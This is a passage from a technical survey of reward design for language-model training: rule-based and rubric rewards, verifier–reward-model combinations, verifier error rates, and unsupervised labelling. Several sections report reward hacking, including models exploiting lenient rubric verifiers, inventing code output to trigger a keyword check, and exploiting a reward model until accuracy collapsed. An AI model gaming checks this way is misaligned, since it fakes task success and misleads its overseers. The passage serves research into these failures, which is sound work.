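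OpenAI changed the reward because its earlier model o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting pyrotechnic material when asked neutrally, but refused when a request for the same details sounded more suspicious. The new reward depends on what the reply contains, and multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score instead of adding them.

One advantage of a written rule, even when it only expresses a policy, is consistency. A single verifier applies the same wording to every reply, whereas raters need regular audits and fresh instructions. But the verifier also repeats its mistakes. The largest verifier that Mu and colleagues tested averaged 93.6% accuracy across propositions, but only 82.9% on whether a reply fully complied with the request. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier would not remove such errors, just as more votes don't remove a bias that raters share, but developers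 can measure them on a few hundred hand-labelled replies.

Rules are also easy to update. Refitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, while changing the instructions to raters may mean discarding labels and collecting new ones. The developer must still retrain the language model and check that the verifier applies the new wording correctly.

Finally, people can read a rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a reward model's parameters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing the Model Spec, the company's rules for model behaviour, lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is intended and forces the company to make changes openly. However, the published rules omit some internal policy distinctions, and the policy that Mu and colleagues released was a simplified example, not one in use.

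### Who writes the rules

One objection to such rules is that they replace the judgement of many raters with that of one company. The usual reply is that OpenAI hired its safety raters to apply a policy, not to decide it, so most of the differences in judgement that the rules remove were never meant to affect the labels. Some of the raters' judgements were also narrow, as the hotline example shows. This reply answers the objection only if people outside the company can influence the policy.

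For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible replies to sensitive prompts. A model that applied the Model Spec agreed with them about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, so the measured agreement depends partly on which model applies it. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and set others aside. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a project with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went further and trained a model on principles gathered from the public.

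Asking people to write the rules preserves their reasons, but combining those rules can still leave some of the reasons out. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, mostly from the same participants and partly written by them. The full version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria, while a shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked for no religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another asked for relevant Islamic context. The short version contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the group's dominant views.

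In a follow-up study, individual participants preferred the reply that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. They therefore reflect typical opinion better than they reflect any one person's. The same is true of the majority labels that reward models learn from.

OpenAI still makes the final decision on changes to its Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve it. OpenAI argues for keeping explicit rules because greater intelligence doesn't determine how a model should trade one value against another, so people need something written to argue over. This argument supports having rules, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI should make the final decision about them.

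### Rewards computed from rubrics

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4. Other researchers have since applied the same idea well beyond safety. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions with a rubric for each, meaning a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model wrote the rubrics, usually with a reference answer to guide it. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

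$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In a variant that did better overall, a judge model read the rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula.

A model trained with this variant scored 35.9% on 1,000 test cases from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training on a judge's scores without a rubric gave 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge could see a reference answer. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, about the same as the machine-written ones, but machine-written rubrics generated without reference answers gave only 32.0%. A fixed list of generic criteria also did worse than rubrics tailored to each question.

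Some of that gain may reflect errors in GPT-4o-mini's grading rather than better answers, because the model both supplied the reward and graded the main tests. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on individual criteria matched those of a panel of stronger models only 76% to 83% of the time. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and tracked the criteria for which the trained model newly received credit. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

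The main danger of verifier errors is that training favours the answers the verifier misjudges, so a verifier that is usually right on ordinary answers becomes less reliable. A better verifier helps a great deal. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, which matched the panel 92% of the time, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Better verification can't make up for criteria missing from a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models compare a model's answers from before and after medical training with the stronger verifier. The judges chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something,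 and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved that this imbalance caused the decline. The judges were also language models and may have been biased, and each set-up had only one training run.

OpenAI's safety rules are less exposed to this problem, because most of the conditions for a hard refusal are about what the response should leave out. Mu and colleagues also kept the helpfulness reward model, which can reward qualities that the rules omit. They recommend the same combination for tasks such as essay writing, with rules for requirements that are easy to state, such as avoiding slang, and human labels for qualities like coherence.

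Researchers are now trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

In some methods, the preference label overrides the rule instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, gave a language model pairs of answers with their preference labels and had it write rubrics that explained the choices. The model then judged each pair again using its rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the label. *CDRRM* (2026) applies a similar filter. The reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on the remaining rubrics beat others of its size by 8.4% on average across several benchmarks. The filter removes poorly written rubrics, but it also removes good ones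 that contradict a mistaken label. In the pens example, it would discard a rubric that required the answer to be 8 dollars, because that contradicts the rater's choice, and would keep one that required a warm opening and numbered steps.

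## Adding a verifier to a reward model by sum or by gate

OpenAI fitted the weights of its safety rules so that the rules overrode the reward model in nearly every conflict. Two later designs combine a verifier with a reward model without fitting any weights. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds the two scores, so a high reward-model score can outweigh a failed check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses the verifier as a gate that sorts answers into accepted and rejected groups, and the reward model ranks answers only within each group.

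### Checkers for facts and instructions

Peng and colleagues' system, RewardAgent, gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the reward

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the score from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that represents human preference. $A_x$ is the set of checkers that apply to the prompt, and $a_i$ is the score from checker $i$. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1.

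A language model called the router reads the prompt and a short description of each checker, then chooses the factuality checker, the instruction checker, both or neither.

The factuality checker compares two answers at a time. A language model finds a key point on which they contradict each other and writes a query that could settle it. The model then scores both answers against evidence from a web search or its own knowledge. Checking only the differences saves searches. An error both answers share goes unchecked, but this does little harm when the aim is to choose between them.

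The instruction checker handles requirements that a program can test, such as length, format or forbidden words. A language model lists the requirements in the prompt and writes a short Python function for each. If a function crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again. Each function returns 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The checker's score is the average of these values.

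When the reward model and the checker disagree, a sum with fixed weights favors the one whose scores differ more between the answers. If the reward model puts the wrong pen answer two points ahead, a checker that adds one point to the correct answer can't reverse the order. Averaging across requirements weakens each one further, since an answer that breaks one of five loses only 0.2 points.

The factuality score may have a different scale. Peng and colleagues describe it as running from 0 to 1, but their published scoring prompt uses a scale of 1 to 10. If those scores were added without rescaling, a factual error could lower the reward by up to nine times as much as breaking every instruction in the prompt. Setting all the weights to 1 therefore doesn't give the sources equal influence.

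### RewardAgent's results

Peng and colleagues used three benchmarks to test how often RewardAgent picked the better of two answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench include pairs that differ in factual accuracy. For the third, IFBench, they wrote 444 prompts, each with several requirements, and paired an answer that met them all with one that didn't.

With GPT-4o mini as its language model, RewardAgent averaged 72.5%, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini alone. On the harder RM-Bench pairs, ArmoRM's accuracy was only 34.6%, worse than guessing, while RewardAgent's was 60.2%. The added scores were therefore large enough to reverse many of ArmoRM's mistakes. Using web search instead of the model's own knowledge lowered the average to 70.3%, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material.

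To find out what the checkers contributed, the researchers replaced one or both with a single step in which the same language model scored the answer directly. They also ran a version in which they chose the right checker for each benchmark in advance, so the router couldn't make a mistake:

| Version with GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkers | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
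| Direct score instead of factuality checker | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Direct score instead of instruction checker | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Direct scores instead of both | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Right checker chosen in advance | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |

Each checker helped most on the benchmark it was built for. The language model had the same information when it scored answers directly, so the gain came from having it identify the disputed point and check that point separately.

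The router made little difference with GPT-4o mini but a large difference with Llama 3 8B, a weaker model. When Llama 3 8B ran the router and the factuality checker, choosing the right checker in advance raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 73.1%.

Peng and colleagues then used RewardAgent to label preferences. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 54.8% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Training on labels from ArmoRM alone lowered it to 51.6%, while training on labels from RewardAgent, running on small open models, raised it to 55.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 52.7% with ArmoRM's labels and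 to 58.2% with RewardAgent's.

The benefit was less consistent for pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers were written by other models. RewardAgent's labels again did better than ArmoRM's on TriviaQA (55.1% vs. 52.5%) but slightly worse on TruthfulQA (44.1% vs. 45.0%).

### Ranking within accepted and rejected answers

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, trains models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem. A rule-based verifier gives each answer a verdict $r_{\mathrm{rule}}$ of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected), and a reward model gives it a score $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$. HERO then computes the reward:

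$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, s & \text{if } r_{\mathrm{rule}} = 0 \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, s & \text{if } r_{\mathrm{rule}} = 1 \end{cases} \qquad s = \frac{r_{\mathrm{RM}} - \min r_{\mathrm{RM}}}{\max r_{\mathrm{RM}} - \min r_{\mathrm{RM}} + \epsilon}$$

The minimum and maximum cover only the answers with the same verdict, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The term $s$ therefore ranges from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer in each such group to almost 1 for the highest-scoring one.

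A rejected answer earns at most $\alpha$, while an accepted answer earns at least $1-\beta$. The difference is at least

$$(1-\beta) - \alpha = 1 - (\alpha+\beta)$$

which is positive whenever $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1. An accepted answer then always outranks a rejected one, whatever the reward model's scores. The formula doesn't ensure this by itself, because Tao and colleagues allow both constants to be as high as 1. If both were 0.6, an accepted answer could earn 0.4 and a rejected one nearly 0.6. In practice they used 0.05 or 0.1, which leaves a gap of at least 0.8.

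If the model wrote only the two pen answers, each would be alone in its group and get the group's lowest reward. With both constants at 0.05, the wrong answer would get −0.05 and the correct one 0.95, even if the reward model scored the wrong one 100 points higher.

HERO uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt. When the verifier accepts or rejects all the answers to a prompt, it gives them equal rewards, and the model learns nothing from them. HERO's ranking within groups lets the model learn in those cases, but the reward model alone determines what it learns. A small $\alpha$ may not limit the reward model's influence there. If training divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, a spread of 0.1 has the same effect as a spread of 1.

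### HERO's results on hard-to-verify problems

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 problems at a time. They called a problem easy to verify if the verifier had accepted a trial answer to it, and hard to verify if the verifier had rejected one. The hard-to-verify set may therefore include problems where the trial answer was wrong. The researchers tested the models on four problem sets with easily checked answers and two without. For those two, GPT-4o compared each of the models' answers with a reference answer.

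| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

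HERO did best in every row, and its largest lead was on hard-to-verify tests after training on easy-to-verify problems. The lead shrank to about two points when the training problems were hard to verify, as one would expect, since HERO relies on the verifier's verdicts. Replacing the rule-based verifier with a 7-billion-parameter language model also helped, even without HERO. In a separate training run on easy-to-verify problems, with the language model's verdicts as the only reward, the score on the hard-to-verify tests was 62.5%, compared with 57.1% for the rule-based verifier and 66.3% for HERO.

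Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the answers the verifier rejected. On HardVerify-Math, the smaller of the two hard-to-verify tests, ranking these answers while giving all accepted ones the same reward raised the score from 62.2% to 68.4%. Some rejected answers may have been correct but in unusual formats, and the reward model could rank these above the wrong ones.

Tao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the verifier's verdict and the reward model's score, and report that this naive blending destabilized training. With 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight on the verdict, the final scores on HardVerify-Math were 60.2%, 61.4% and 60.4%, about the same as the 61.0% from the verifier alone. HERO scored 73.2%. It also gives extra weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely, but it still scored 69.4% without that weighting.

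Mismatched scales are one possible reason for the failure. The reward model's scores often differ by several points, whereas the verifier's verdict is 0 or 1. If the researchers blended raw scores, a lead of more than 9 points would outweigh the verdict even with 90% of the weight on the verifier. The result is therefore stronger evidence against summing scores without rescaling them than against sums in general. Peng and colleagues' sum did improve on its reward model, although they used it to choose between finished answers and to label pairs, not as a reward that a model could learn to exploit.

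Such exploitation was rapid when HERO's reward model was the only source of reward. On hard-to-verify problems, its average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within the first 100 training steps. Over the same period, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20%. Under the gate, an answer the verifier rejects cannot receive more than $\alpha$, however high its reward model score.

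These experiments are only an analogy for human preference, because HERO's reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, learned mostly from whether answers were correct. In a sample of training problems, it ranked an accepted answer above a rejected one 79% of the time on average, so it seldom conflicted with the verifier. A reward model trained on raters' choices may favour fluent wrong answers much more often. The gate would still place accepted answers above them, but if the verifier gave every answer to a problem the same verdict, the raters' bias would determine which one the model being trained learned from.

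Other developers keep the two signals further apart. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) use a model that scores individual reasoning steps, but only when every answer to a problem fails the verifier. Adding the verifier's verdict to the score of every step was less effective. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that separates the signals by task, with correctness rewards for tasks with a known answer and preference rewards for open-ended ones. This avoids conflicts between the signals, but raters' preferences then do not affect how the model explains its mathematics.

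### How often verifiers are wrong

A gate makes each verdict final, so a right answer that the verifier rejects can't rise above an accepted one. Tao and colleagues measured how often this might happen by running several verifiers on 750 answers to the HardVerify-Math problems:

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Rules: math_verify, as used in HERO | 68.4% | 0.0% |
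| Rules: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Language model: general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of 3 or more | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of 5 or more | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The published rates imply that about 386 of the 750 answers were right. The strictest checker, math_reward, accepted only 40 answers, of which 39 were right. It rejected the other 710, and about 347 of those were right too. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but rejection lowers the probability only from 51% to 49%.

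The checker in HERO accepted no wrong answers in this test, but about a quarter of the answers it rejected were right. AceMath-7B-RM, by contrast, was wrong more often when it accepted an answer than when it rejected one. With a threshold of 1, about 32% of the answers it accepted were wrong, while only 14% of those it rejected were right.

The test is harder than most because half of its problems were chosen for having answers in formats that lead checkers to wrongly reject them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on ordinary mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

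Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Software tests tend to let wrong programs through. In one study, an attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled repair tasks. Many tests written by a language model instead rejected the correct fix. Language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, such a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

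### Full stops and near misses

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false negatives without relying on human judgement. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, so any rejection of a rewritten answer was a mistake. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, including tests with deliberately wrong answers.

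The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. Two of them were the same library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Difficult mathematics caused few of the failures. In the library's default setting for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of them. For example, the checker could accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop at the end.

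One checker returned a verdict in 87.3% of cases and never rejected an equivalent answer. In the other 12.7%, it crashed or ran out of time. A system that corrects labels has to record these failures separately, because if it counts them as rejections, it could override a rater who was right.

The same checker also accepted some wrong answers, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward, so 10,001 passed for 10,000. Overall, it accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers, all of them in the higher range. A developer could therefore rely on it to catch these errors in small amounts, such as the price of pens, but not in large ones, such as those in a company's accounts.

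Xin did not train any models, and real answers don't contain these variations in the same proportions. The figures therefore show which answers a checker gets wrong, but not its error rate in normal use. About 2,000 of the reference answers were also artificial. Without them, the acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

### What verifier errors do in training

Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier by two error rates. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the verdict. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the probability that it rejects a right one. If the errors depend on nothing else, the average verdict is

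$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\, r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ on average, and a right answer earns $J$ more. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which removes $\rho^+$ and leaves $J$ as the strength of the signal. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a $J$ of 0. $J$ is about 0.10 for the strict math_reward checker and 0.68 for the checker in HERO.

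*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of GRPO, accuracy rises towards 100% if $J$ is positive and falls to zero if it is negative. A smaller positive $J$ mainly makes the rise slower. The paper's experiments on programming problems showed the same reversal.

However, $J$ doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. With $J$ at 0.3 in those experiments, Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. On HardVerify-Math, AceMath-7B-RM with a threshold of 1 has a higher $J$ than the Math-Verify library (0.45 against 0.37), but it accepts nearly half of the wrong answers.

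The difference between the two kinds of error becomes much larger when a model can learn what triggers them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems using a verifier with deliberately built-in errors. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved. False negatives of this kind only delayed learning, because the model could find another way to earn the reward.

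False positives had worse effects. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model learned to write code and invent the code's output. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound calculations, and accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%.

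Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted numbers close to the right answer, like the checker Xin found accepting 10,001 for 10,000. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, and learning stalled. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start but led to even lower accuracy, so the initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm to accuracy.

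Using a correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the loss when learning had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two.

Stored preference labels are less exposed to this problem. The answers already exist, so training can't adapt them to the verifier, and only its error rates on those answers matter. The problem returns if developers train a model on the corrected labels, collect new answers from it and label those with the same verifier.

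### Correcting verdicts for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates, a simple formula can remove the errors on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each verdict with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

AceMath-7B-RM has an estimated false positive rate of 2.0% and false negative rate of 39.2% on primary-school mathematics problems. With these values, an accepted answer receives a reward of 1.67 and a rejected one receives −0.03. A right answer is accepted 60.8% of the time, so its average reward is $0.608 \times 1.67 - 0.392 \times 0.03$, or 1. The average reward for a wrong answer is 0.

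With this correction, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on AceMath's verdicts reached 59.2% accuracy instead of 52.5%. A smaller Qwen model improved from 70.9% to 73.2%. On programming problems, with a different reward model that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 points or less.

The correction does less than its formula suggests. El Mansouri and colleagues mainly used a variant of GRPO that subtracts each prompt's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so only the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers affects training. Because they used one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, the correction multiplies every gap by the same factor, $1/J$, which is 1.7 here. This is equivalent to taking larger training steps with a weaker KL penalty, and it doesn't make an acceptance count for more than a rejection.

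This may explain an odd result from their tests with simulated errors. At a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% with no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also helps the model generalize, but a weaker penalty could have had the same effect.

The estimated rates are also hard to apply to other data. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers in El Mansouri and colleagues' study but between 18% and 46% in Tao and colleagues' test. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions to easy problems. Tao and colleagues used mistakes that language models had made on hard problems, and such mistakes are probably more convincing. A developer who wants to correct preference labels should therefore test a verifier on answers like those the raters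 saw.

### Different weights for acceptance and rejection

The rule that a correct answer should beat an incorrect one relies on the verifier being right about both answers. Suppose a rater prefers answer A, but math_reward accepts only answer B. B is almost certainly correct, but on problems like those in HardVerify-Math, A has a roughly even chance of being correct too. The rater may have chosen the clearer of two correct answers, in which case reversing the label would replace a sound judgement with a verifier error caused by formatting.

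Neither design accounts for whether the verifier is better at recognizing right answers or wrong ones. RewardAgent's sum adds the same point either way, and HERO's gate puts the same distance between accepted and rejected answers. Acceptance and rejection should have different weights, set by how often the verifier rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, but how far a verdict should move a label also depends on how reliable the rater is.

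Some developers already recheck only one of a verifier's two verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Its developers had examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. The second check raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by about 6%. The second check's false-positive rate is unreported, so it may also let some wrong answers through. If a language-model judge accepts answers too readily, the second check should apply to the answers it accepts.

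## Replacing human labels with logical consistency

For many prompts, nobody can write a verifier, but rules that relate labels to one another still apply. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combined such rules with a language model's own judgements to label data without human labels. The paper supports looking for alternatives to human supervision by citing the 2024 experiments, also led by Jiaxin Wen, in which preference training made models more misleading.

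The method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts from a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text. ICM searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. It draws directly on what the model learned from text, whereas PLC-DPO's margins depend on training with raters' labels.

### Mutual predictability and contradictions

Each example $x_i$ is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and its label $y_i$ is True or False. For a labelled set $D$, the mutual predictability is

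$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)$$

To compute each term of the score, the researchers put every labelled example except one in the prompt and measure the probability that the model gives to the missing label. The score is high when the labels follow a pattern that lets the model predict each one from the rest.

One such pattern is useless. If every label is True, the model predicts the next True with near certainty. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract the number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

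$$U(D) = \alpha\, \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Two logical consistency rules replace the human labels. The first is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. The second is that if A is better than B, then B can't be better than A.

Wen and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ by hand, starting at 50 and lowering it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels. At 50, the penalty for a contradiction is tiny. The formula counts each contradictory pair once in each order, so a contradiction lowers $U$ by 2 points, the same as reducing one label's probability from 90% to about 86.5%. Chang and colleagues penalized violations of their citation rules far more heavily. Maximizing $U$ alone left many contradictions, so Wen and colleagues added a repair step.

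### Search and repair

Trying every possible labelling is impractical, so ICM uses a version of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result in order to escape a dead end:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that share a rule with a labelled one get up to 100 times the usual chance.
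3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable, given all the others.
4. Repair any contradictions this creates.
5. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

A new label that the model gives a 90% probability lowers $U$ by about 5.3 points, unless it makes other labels easier to predict. The search would keep that label 59% of the time at the first step, but less than 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. The search can undo early mistakes because it returns to old labels. Starting with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

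To see how a repair works, suppose the set already marks the claim "the pens cost 24 dollars" as True, and the search now marks "the pens cost 8 dollars" as True. The repair compares the combinations that the rule allows and picks the one with the highest score. If the other labels in the set follow correctness, the model might give a 90% probability to 8 being right and 20% to 24. If they follow polished presentation instead, it might give 30% and 70%. Ignoring the effect of these two labels on each other and on the rest, the score ranks the combinations by the product of their probabilities:

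| Labels for the two claims | Allowed | Other labels follow correctness | Other labels follow presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both True | No | 18% | 21% |
| Only 24 True | Yes | 2% | 49% |
| Only 8 True | Yes | 72% | 9% |
| Both False | Yes | 8% | 21% |

In the first case, the repair changes the old label and marks only 8 as True. In the second, it keeps 24 as True and marks 8 as False. The rule allows only one of the claims to be True, and which one depends on the model and the other labels.

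### Comparisons with human and gold labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and in Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the fourth task, it picks which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models on new examples after training on each set of labels. Gold labels are the datasets' reference answers.

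| Task | Gold labels | Crowd labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On Alpaca, ICM scored 2.5 points higher than training on human preference labels. One person labeled each training pair, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority's choice better than training on single raters' labels did. The result can't show that ICM is more accurate than people's collective judgment, because the majority vote defined the right answer.

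The gender task avoids this problem because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Five annotators reached an estimated 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for ICM. Wen and colleagues chose the task because models are much better at it than people, not because they wanted to predict gender. The annotators' labels for the training examples were perfectly consistent but only 53.8% accurate, so labels can satisfy the consistency rule completely and still be little better than guessing.

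The largest experiment trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train the assistant on 250,000 attempts at tasks. They trained a second assistant with a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants, which did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were better. Verifiers are also easiest to build for mathematics and coding.

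The reward models themselves were less evenly matched. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 ICM labels, which beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%. The first version of the paper, from Anthropic, reported a clearer win for ICM with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained using ICM beat its human-supervised counterpart in 60% of comparisons.

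### How much the rules add

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. These claims can be labelled True or False in 16 ways, and requiring exactly one claim in each pair to be True leaves four of those ways. Two of them favour good conduct in one pair and bad conduct in the other, so their labels are harder to predict from one another. The other two are exact opposites, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and hacking. Both obey the rule and follow a single pattern, so only the model's understanding of "harmless" favours the right one.

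The rules matter most when the model would otherwise give every example the same label. Without the rules, this happened almost every time on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to their results and that the rules mainly prevent this collapse.

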